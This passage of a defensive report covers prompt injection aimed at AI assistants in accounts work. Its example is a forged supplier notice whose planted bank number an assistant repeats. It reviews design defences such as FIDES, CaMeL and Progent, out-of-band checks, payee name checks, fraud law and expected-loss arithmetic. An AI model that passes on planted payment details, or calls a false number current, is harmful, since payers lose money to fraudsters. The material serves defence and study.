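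Every such policy depends on accurate labels. Narisetty and colleagues point out that designers normally treat the user's own message as trusted, although a fraudster can trick a user into pasting text from outside. They also say that FIDES, as deployed, treats data as trusted if someone forgot to label it. If an employee copies the number from the forged notice into the accounts system, the number gains a trusted label although nobody has verified it.

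### Showing the source record directly

The accounts entry is a field in a database, so ordinary software can fetch the number and display it. The model then only has to work out which supplier and which details the clerk wants.

FIDES already has a suitable mechanism. Its planning model can write a reply that contains the name of a variable, and the software can fill in the value afterwards. Costa and colleagues designed this to keep untrusted text away from the model and did not test it as a way to protect payment details, but a developer could use the same method for a trusted record:

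1. The model recognises a request for bank details and passes the supplier's name to a lookup tool.
2. The tool finds the supplier in the accounts system and stores the account number in a variable.
3. The model writes a reply with the variable's name where the number should go.
4. The app inserts the number and shows the supplier's registered name next to it.

A forged notice can't change the digits in the last step, because the model never writes them. But a model that has read the notice might look up a different supplier with a similar name, or say that the number on the screen is out of date and give the attacker's number instead. Showing the registered name helps with the first problem. For the second, the app can block any other account number in the model's text, which is much easier than detecting a false number because the software only has to recognise the format. Keeping emails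 out of the context for this kind of question would be simpler still.

This design also limits what a relay can do. If the relay carries only the model's text and the app inserts the number afterwards, the relay's operator never handles the number. A malicious browser extension could still change the number on the screen.

Most of the work is in building the lookups, because each type of fact needs its own. A company could justify this for bank details and perhaps for suppliers' phone numbers, but not for everything an employee might ask about. The method also needs a source record, and it displays whatever that record contains, even if a fraudster has already persuaded someone to change the record.

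### Whether prompt injection can be eliminated

OpenAI wrote in a December 2025 post that prompt injection, like online scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company aims to find new attacks before criminals do and to make attacks harder and more expensive to carry out. The post's examples are of agents that take wrongful actions, such as forwarding tax documents, rather than assistants that report false facts.

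The NCSC's position is similar. David C argues that there may never be a complete fix like the one for SQL injection, because a language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that an attacker can trick into using authority the attacker lacks. He advises developers to reduce the risk and limit the damage, preferably with safeguards that don't rely on a language model. He adds that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

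He also describes a simple rule proposed on social media: when a model processes text from someone, it should have only that person's privileges. If the clerk's company applied this rule to answers as well as actions, an assistant that had read a stranger's email could no longer state a supplier's bank details, because the stranger has no authority to set them. The Record reports that one person who proposed such a rule acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

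Those who argue that system design can contain the problem also accept that a language model can't reliably separate commands from data. Narisetty and colleagues therefore argue that software outside the model should decide which actions to allow. They point out that programmers defeated SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart, not by getting better at recognising malicious text.

The researchers tested this idea on Progent, a system that checks each tool call against a set of rules. On Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they designed to get around it succeeded 2.6% of the time. But the share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 45% to 27%, and the assistant needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The researchers acknowledge that they tested one handwritten attack on one small model, and that the attack may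 have been weak. They work for a company that builds tools of this kind.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. David C recommends Debenedetti and colleagues' work on design, and OpenAI uses safeguards outside the model as well as training. A design such as CaMeL can stop a model from taking particular actions after planted text has fooled it, but does not stop the text from fooling it. The same approach can protect a supplier's account number, because the company has the number on record and can make its software use only that one. It offers much less protection for a summary of a long email discussion, where any sentence might be false and there may be no record to check it against.

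Some jobs also require the assistant to use a stranger's text. A new supplier's first invoice may be the only document with its account number, so the assistant has no trusted record to fetch. Narisetty and colleagues call tasks that have to act on untrusted content the deepest open problem in this area. The current answer is to ask the user for approval, but an attacker can try to manipulate that too, and people may approve automatically if they are asked too often. To verify the account number, the user would need to compare the invoice with something its sender could not have written.

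## Checking payment details and other high-stakes facts outside the assistant

Checking an account number is useful only if the check goes through a second channel that the attacker does not control. Security specialists call this an out-of-band check. If the number came from a forged email, a clerk who replies to ask whether the email is genuine will reach the person who forged it. In the same few minutes, the clerk could reach the supplier by calling a phone number the company has used for years.

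### Checks that lead back to the attacker

Fraudsters prepare for checks made through a channel they have taken over. In the Canadian payroll thefts that Microsoft investigated, the attackers' inbox rule hid every message containing "direct deposit" or "bank", so the personnel department could have emailed the employee several times without reaching them. In Barracuda's simulation, the attackers could pose as the chief executive and answer the finance team's follow-up questions in real time.

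Asking the assistant again is also a weak check, because the forged notice is still in the mailbox. The search will probably retrieve it again, and the model will probably repeat the false number. Another company's assistant will give the same number if it reads the same mailbox and finds only the notice.

We can put a figure on how little a repeated answer proves. Let *f* be the chance that a number is false before the check. Let α be the chance that the check confirms a false number and β the chance that it confirms a true one. If the check confirms the number, the chance that it is nevertheless false is

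*f*α / (*f*α + (1 − *f*)β).

Suppose *f* is 1% and β is 99%. If the assistant repeats a false number 95% of the time (α = 95%), a second matching answer reduces the chance of error only from 1% to 0.96%. If a call to the supplier wrongly confirms a false number 2% of the time (α = 2%), a call that confirms the number reduces the chance of error from 1% to 0.02%. These inputs are invented, but the comparison depends mostly on α, which is close to 1 for any check that relies on the same planted text.

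A different answer is more useful, because it shows that at least one of the two numbers is wrong. So the clerk loses nothing by asking again, as long as they still make the call when the answers match.

The table lists some checks on a number from a forged email, and what the attacker would need to defeat each one.

| Check | What the attacker needs |
| --- | --- |
| Ask the same assistant again | Nothing more |
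| Ask another assistant that reads the same mailbox | Usually nothing more |
| Reply to the email | Nothing more |
| Call the number in the email | Somebody to answer the phone |
| Call a number from an AI search answer | A false phone number planted on the web |
| Open the supplier's entry in the accounts system | An employee who has already copied the false number into it |
| Call a number on file since before the email arrived | Control of the supplier's phone line, or an accomplice there |
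| Use the bank's payee name check | An account in a matching name, or a clerk who ignores the result |

The accounts entry is usually a good check, unless an employee recently changed it because of an email. A forged notice of new bank details can also include a new phone number, and if an employee updates both, the next call to verify the details will go to the attacker.

### What the check digits in an IBAN show

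Payment software checks an IBAN automatically, using the two check digits that follow the country code. The standard published example is a fictitious British one, GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 32. The software tests it in three steps:

1. It moves the first four characters to the end, which gives WEST12345698765432GB82.
2. It replaces each letter with a number, from A = 10 to Z = 35. W becomes 32, E becomes 14 and so on, which gives 3214282912345698765432161182.
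3. It divides the result by 97. The IBAN is valid only if the remainder is 1.

Here the remainder is 1, so the number passes. Suppose the clerk types 3 instead of 2 as the last digit. Six digits follow that position in the rearranged number, so the mistake adds 1,000,000, which leaves a remainder of 27 when divided by 97. The remainder for the whole number becomes 28, and the software rejects it. The test catches every mistake in a single digit and every swap of two neighbouring digits. A number made up at random has about a 1 in 97 chance of passing.

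A fraudster's own IBAN always passes this test. Suppose he holds account 12345678 at the same imaginary branch. Its IBAN, GB89 WEST 1234 5612 3456 78, becomes 3214282912345612345678161189, which also leaves a remainder of 1 because his bank calculated the digits 89 to produce that result when it opened the account. The test checks whether somebody copied an account number correctly, not who owns the account.

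### A procedure for individuals

Somebody paying a builder or the deposit on a house has no accounts department, but can still check the number in a few minutes.

1. Open the source record. This might be the signed contract, an earlier bill that was paid without trouble, or the payee's entry in the banking app. An email that the assistant links to is not enough, because it may be the forgery itself.
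2. Compare the whole number. The two IBANs above are identical from the fifth character to the fourteenth, so a glance at the middle would miss the difference.
3. Call the payee on a number already held, such as the one in the contract, and ask them to read out their account number. Someone who is asked only "Is this right?" may say yes without looking. An incoming call doesn't count, because the caller could be anyone.
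4. Read the bank's name warning before sending the money. Type the name from the contract, not one that came with the account number.

The payer can skip these checks when paying a saved payee whose details haven't changed, provided they pick the payee from the list instead of typing an account number. The call matters most for a first payment or a change of details.

Anyone who has already sent money to the wrong account should call their bank immediately. In the UK, the Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week* recommends calling the bank through 159, a number set up for reporting scams. Using 159 also means the caller doesn't have to search for the bank's number.

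### Controls for organisations

An organisation can arrange payments so that a false number in an assistant's reply cannot end up in a payment. The clerk chooses the supplier from a list, and the payment system fills in the account number from the supplier's record. The assistant can still find the invoice, explain what it is for and say when it is due, but neither the clerk nor an agent copies numbers from its reply into payment fields. If the assistant displays account numbers, it can take them directly from the record by the method described in the previous section.

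This rule relies on the supplier record being correct, so the organisation has to control who can change it. Only a few named employees should be able to do so, the system should log every change, and the person who changes a supplier's details should not also approve payments to that supplier. Fidelity Bank's *Nacha Fraud Monitoring Phase 2* recommends this separation of duties to its business customers, along with dual control and procedures for changed account information.

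Before changing a supplier's payment details, an employee should call the supplier on the number already on record and note who confirmed the change. The same check should apply to changes to employees' salary accounts and to requests from senior staff. A rule that exempted chief executives would not have stopped the payment in Barracuda's simulation.

New suppliers are harder to check because the company has no earlier number to call. The employee who negotiated the contract may know somebody at the supplier, and the company can ask for bank details at a meeting instead of by email. Otherwise it can look for a phone number in an official business register, though calling that number confirms less than calling one that has worked for years.

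Two-person approval helps only if the second person looks at different evidence. If one employee enters a number from the assistant's reply and a colleague approves it after asking the assistant the same question, the second approval adds no independent check. The colleague should compare the number with the supplier record and, if the details are new, with the note of the call.

A hold on new payees delays the first payment to a new or changed account, perhaps for two working days. The delay is useful if the company uses it to, for example, notify the supplier of the change by letter or text message at its old contact details. A company can also send a very small payment and phone the supplier to ask whether it arrived. Without the phone call, a test payment doesn't show that the account belongs to the supplier, because an attacker's account would accept it too.

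### Payee name checks

A payee name check relies on the payer normally knowing the name of the person or company they want to pay. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) explains that the payer's bank sends the name and account number to the payee's bank, which compares the name with its own records. The payee's bank reports a match, a close match, no match, or that it could not check. For a close match, the payer also sees the name on the account.

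This is an out-of-band check on a forged email, because the answer comes from the bank that holds the attacker's account, and the attacker can't easily change the name in that bank's records. If the clerk enters the supplier's name and the account belongs to a private person with another name, the result should be "no match". The clerk can still send the money, as PwC Legal points out, so the check only works if somebody acts on the result.

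The UK calls its service Confirmation of Payee. The country's six largest banking groups had to adopt it by June 2020, and it has since expanded to more than 320 organisations. According to the Payment Systems Regulator, it covers more than 99% of payments over Faster Payments, the UK's near-instant transfer system, and handles over two million checks a day.

Credit Connect's *Bank of Ireland fined £3.7m after missing Confirmation of Payee safeguard deadline* reports that the bank introduced the safeguard 14 months late. In that time, its customers sent £6.9 billion to over 1.14 million new payees without it.

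The EU's version is Verification of Payee. According to the European Central Bank, it became mandatory in euro-area countries on 9 October 2025 and will become mandatory in other member states on 9 July 2027. The scheme had 2,768 participating banks and payment firms by April 2026, according to *EPC Update on Payment Schemes and VOP* (2026), published by the European Payments Council, the industry body that runs it. The council is also consulting on extending the scheme to payments in other currencies and to some countries outside the European Economic Area, with a new version planned for November 2027.

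#### Whether name checks reduce fraud

*Confirmation of Payee*, an article on the website of Pay.UK, which operates Faster Payments, reports a 53% fall in the rate of claims to recover misdirected payments. This is good evidence that the payee check catches mistakes, but weaker evidence that it stops fraud, because a fraudster can prepare the victim for the warning.

The UK's fraud figures are consistent with name checks having some benefit. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) counts payment-redirection fraud mainly under "invoice and mandate scams". Cases on personal accounts fell 63%, from 2,903 in 2020 to 1,088 in 2025, while cases on business accounts fell 33%, from 1,818 to 1,217. Banks introduced other protections in the same years, so the figures don't show how much of the fall came from name checks. UK Finance suggests that businesses' regular large payments make a fraudulent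 one harder to spot, which might help explain why their cases fell less.

#### Mismatches and false alarms

Early results from the EU show that legitimate payments often fail the check. In *Verification of Payee*, Cazenave and Hollette report that 66% of checks in December and January produced a match, 13% a close match, 19% no match and 2% no answer. These figures are consistent with their observations at the French bank Natixis. One cause is that companies often trade under a name that differs from their legal one. Payers have also received imperfect matches after copying a name from an official bank document.

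If a fifth of checks fail, a warning by itself says little about fraud. Suppose that one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent and that 90% of fraudulent payments produce no match. Then the share of "no match" results that involve fraud is about

(0.0001 × 0.9) / 0.19 ≈ 0.05%,

or one in 2,100. The fraud figures are assumptions, but even if fraud were ten times as common, more than 99% of the warnings would be false alarms. A clerk who sees many of them will probably learn to click past them.

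A company can make the warning more meaningful by correcting the names in its supplier records. This takes little work because the bank's reply to a close match includes the correct name. Cazenave and Hollette have already seen a slight shift from close matches to exact ones. Once a supplier's name has matched for a year, a sudden "no match" after a change of bank details is a strong reason to stop.

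Fraudsters have started to work around the check. In the same article, the anti-fraud coordinator Chrystel-Anne Pomel reports that some tell the victim the check works better for individuals and suggest naming the company's chief financial officer as the payee. If the clerk types that person's name and the account is in that name, the check returns a match. An attacker could do the same by falsifying the assistant's reply to include an account name along with the account number. The match would then confirm that the name and number belong together, but not that the account belongs to the supplier, so the clerk has to take the payee's name from the supplier record.

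The EU check also fits company payments less well than personal ones. The Euro Banking Association's *Implementing VOP for bulks* notes that the check's requirements were designed mainly for consumers. Companies often submit hundreds of payments in one file, where stopping to examine a warning is harder than on a phone screen. Cazenave and Hollette say that checks on these files are not yet fully in place and that most of Natixis's corporate clients are still assessing how to use them. The clerk's payment run may therefore go out without the check that protects the clerk's personal payments.

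### The American rules

In the United States, by contrast, Nacha, which sets the rules for the ACH network that carries many payroll and supplier payments, now requires businesses to have procedures reasonably intended to identify fraud in the payments they send, and to review those procedures at least once a year. According to Nacha's *Risk Management Topics*, the rule applied to the largest senders from March 2026 and to all other businesses from 19 June (in practice 22 June, because of a public holiday).

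The rule introduces the term "False Pretenses" for payments that somebody obtains by lying about who they are, whom they represent or who owns the receiving account. It covers a payment to a false supplier account, whether the clerk got the account number from an email or an assistant. Nacha suggests controlling changes to supplier and payroll details as one suitable procedure.

But the rule doesn't require anyone to check a payment before sending it, although Nacha acknowledges that checking first gives the best chance of preventing fraud. Each business decides how much checking its risk justifies. The rule also doesn't change who is legally responsible for losses.

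A payer with that responsibility can lose a lot of money, as the metal fabricator Studco did. Fraudsters impersonated its steel supplier, and Studco sent them four payments totalling $558,868.71, which it never recovered. Quimbee's *Studco Building Systems US, LLC v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* explains that each payment named the real supplier but carried the number of another person's account at a credit union. The credit union's software flagged the mismatch, but it flagged hundreds or thousands of mismatches every day, and no employee reviewed them.

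Studco sued the credit union. In March 2025 a federal appeals court held that a receiving bank may rely on the account number unless it has "actual knowledge" that the name doesn't match, according to Woods Rogers' *Depository Institution Not Liable in ACH Fraud Case*. A warning that no employee had read did not count as knowledge. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 6 October 2025, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court declines to review Fourth Circuit ruling* (2025). This leaves the ruling in place without endorsing it. An American clerk therefore can't rely on the supplier's name to stop a payment from reaching somebody else.

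### Who bears the loss

The UK gives individuals the strongest protection. Since October 2024, banks have had to refund victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a fraudster tricks someone into making a bank transfer. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) explains that the requirement covers individuals, microenterprises (very small businesses) and eligible charities. The receiving bank pays half of the refund, which gives it a reason to keep fraudsters from opening accounts. Banks must refund up to £85,000 per claim and may deduct up to £100.

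The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that from the start of the scheme to March 2026, banks returned 88% of the money lost in eligible claims, or £316 million. They rejected 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care. Taking care includes paying attention to relevant warnings, so a person who ignored a "no match" warning because an assistant had supplied the number might have a weaker claim. The scheme excludes international payments.

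The clerk's employer is probably too large to qualify. UK Finance's 2025 figures for invoice and mandate scams cover businesses of all sizes and show how much their outcomes differ.

| Account | Cases | Lost | Returned | Share returned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal | 1,088 | £13.3 million | £9.4 million | 71% |
| Business | 1,217 | £28.0 million | £10.6 million | 38% |

The business figures include very small companies that qualify for refunds, so larger companies may recover less than 38%. A company that pays the wrong account will usually still owe the real supplier.

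Customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent bank transfers in the EU in 2024, according to European banking authorities' figures cited in The Paypers' *What PSD3 and PSR change for fraud prevention* (2026). A planned Payment Services Regulation will give consumers a right to a refund when a fraudster impersonates their own bank. The Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) adds that the consumer must report the fraud promptly and must not have been grossly negligent. The right will not cover companies or fraud in which someone impersonates a supplier.

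The regulation helps a company more through the name check. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that the regulation will extend this check to all credit transfers and make the payee's bank compensate the payer's bank if a failure to apply the check caused a defective payment. Parliament scheduled its final vote for 14 December 2026, and the extended check would probably apply from mid-2029.

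### An expected-loss calculation

A company deciding which controls to pay for can estimate what a planted notice would cost it on average. The attack has to pass through four stages, so the expected loss each time somebody asks about the supplier is

*E* = *P*(retrieved) × *P*(adopted) × *P*(unchecked) × *P*(completed) × *L*.

Each probability assumes the attack has passed the earlier stages. "Retrieved" means the search selects the forged notice, and "adopted" means the model gives the number in that notice. "Unchecked" means the clerk uses the number without an independent check, and "completed" means no bank warning or delay stops the payment. *L* is the payment amount.

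For *L* we can use £23,000, the average loss per business case in UK Finance's figures for invoice and mandate scams. The probabilities are assumptions. An adoption rate of 50% is close to what Zou and colleagues measured with one planted passage among five, but no study has measured the other three in a real accounts department. With retrieval at 50%, no check at 60% and completion at 80%, the result is

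0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × £23,000 = 0.12 × £23,000 = £2,760.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Control | Assumed effect | Chance of loss | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 12% | £2,760 |
| A reminder under each reply to check important facts | Unchecked falls from 60% to 50% | 10% | £2,300 |
| A two-day hold on new payees | Completed falls from 80% to 60% | 9% | £2,070 |
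| A model that resists planted facts better | Adopted falls from 50% to 25% | 6% | £1,380 |
| A payee name check that staff take seriously | Completed falls from 80% to 30% | 4.5% | £1,035 |
| A second approver who opens the supplier record | Unchecked falls from 60% to 20% | 4% | £920 |
| Outside email kept out of searches for bank details | Retrieved falls from 50% to 5% | 1.2% | £276 |
| A call-back on every new or changed account | Unchecked falls from 60% to 5% | 1% | £230 |
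| Account numbers filled in only from the supplier record | Unchecked falls from 60% to 1% | 0.2% | £46 |

A company with different assumptions will get a different order. But the model would have to improve a great deal to match a call-back. To reduce the expected loss to £230 by itself, it would have to repeat the false number no more than about 4% of the time, and the company would have to trust that this rate would hold against an attacker who practises on his own copy of it.

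The last row looks best partly because it omits attacks on the supplier record. An attacker who can't get a number from the reply into the payment will try to change that record instead, so the company also needs the call-back.

Multiplying the probabilities can overstate the protection from combining two controls. A call-back and a name check together should reduce the chance of loss to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.3, or about 0.4%, and the expected loss to £86. But if the clerk skips the call because the assistant has described the change of bank as routine, the same description may persuade the clerk to ignore the name warning. The chance that the payment goes through then stays at 80%, and the expected loss is £230, no better than with the call-back alone. Two controls add the most protection when different people operate them using different information.

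Suppose a company has 1,000 suppliers, 50 of which change banks each year, and each call to confirm the new details takes 15 minutes of an employee's time at £30 an hour. The calls cost £375 a year. For each question exposed to a planted notice, they reduce the expected loss from £2,760 to £230, a saving of £2,530, so they pay for themselves if there is one such question about every seven years. The calls also prevent ordinary invoice fraud, which is far better documented, so the company can justify them without knowing how common integrity attacks are.

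The average amount understates the risk to a company that makes large payments, since an attacker can choose which one to redirect. For a payment of £250,000, the expected loss is £30,000 without controls and £2,500 with a call-back. The remaining £2,500 may justify a second call, or a visit to the supplier, for the few largest payments of the year. Refunds would reduce all these losses, though the company shouldn't count on getting one.

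### Phone numbers, web addresses, wallets and doses

Users can check other facts the same way, by comparing the whole value with one from a source the attacker could not have changed.

Phone numbers need particular care because people use them to check other facts. Good sources are the back of the card for a bank, a contract for a supplier, and an earlier booking confirmation for an airline. Another web search may only find more copies of a number the attacker planted.

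A web address can look right and still lead to a fraudulent site. The browser's padlock shows only that the connection is encrypted, and a fraudster's site can have one too. Opening the site from a saved bookmark is safer. A password manager also provides an independent check, because it normally offers to fill in a password only on the site where the user saved it. If it offers nothing on a sign-in page that looks familiar, the address may be wrong.

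Crypto wallet addresses often include a checksum that catches typing errors, but a criminal's address passes the check too, as a criminal's IBAN would. There is usually no bank to compare names or recall the payment. Criminals can also generate addresses until they find one that begins and ends like the real one, so comparing only the first and last few characters is unsafe. The recipient should confirm the full address through another channel, and confirm that a small test payment has arrived before the payer sends the rest. The UK's refund rules exclude payments to crypto exchanges, according to Frontier Economics.

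A patient can compare the dose the assistant gives for a medicine with the pharmacy label or package leaflet, and ask a pharmacist if they differ. A nurse can check it against the prescription and the hospital's approved drug reference. Software that rejects doses outside a normal range can catch slips such as a misplaced decimal point, but a dose in the normal adult range can still be dangerous for a child or somebody with kidney disease. Whoever checks the dose therefore also needs to know about the patient.
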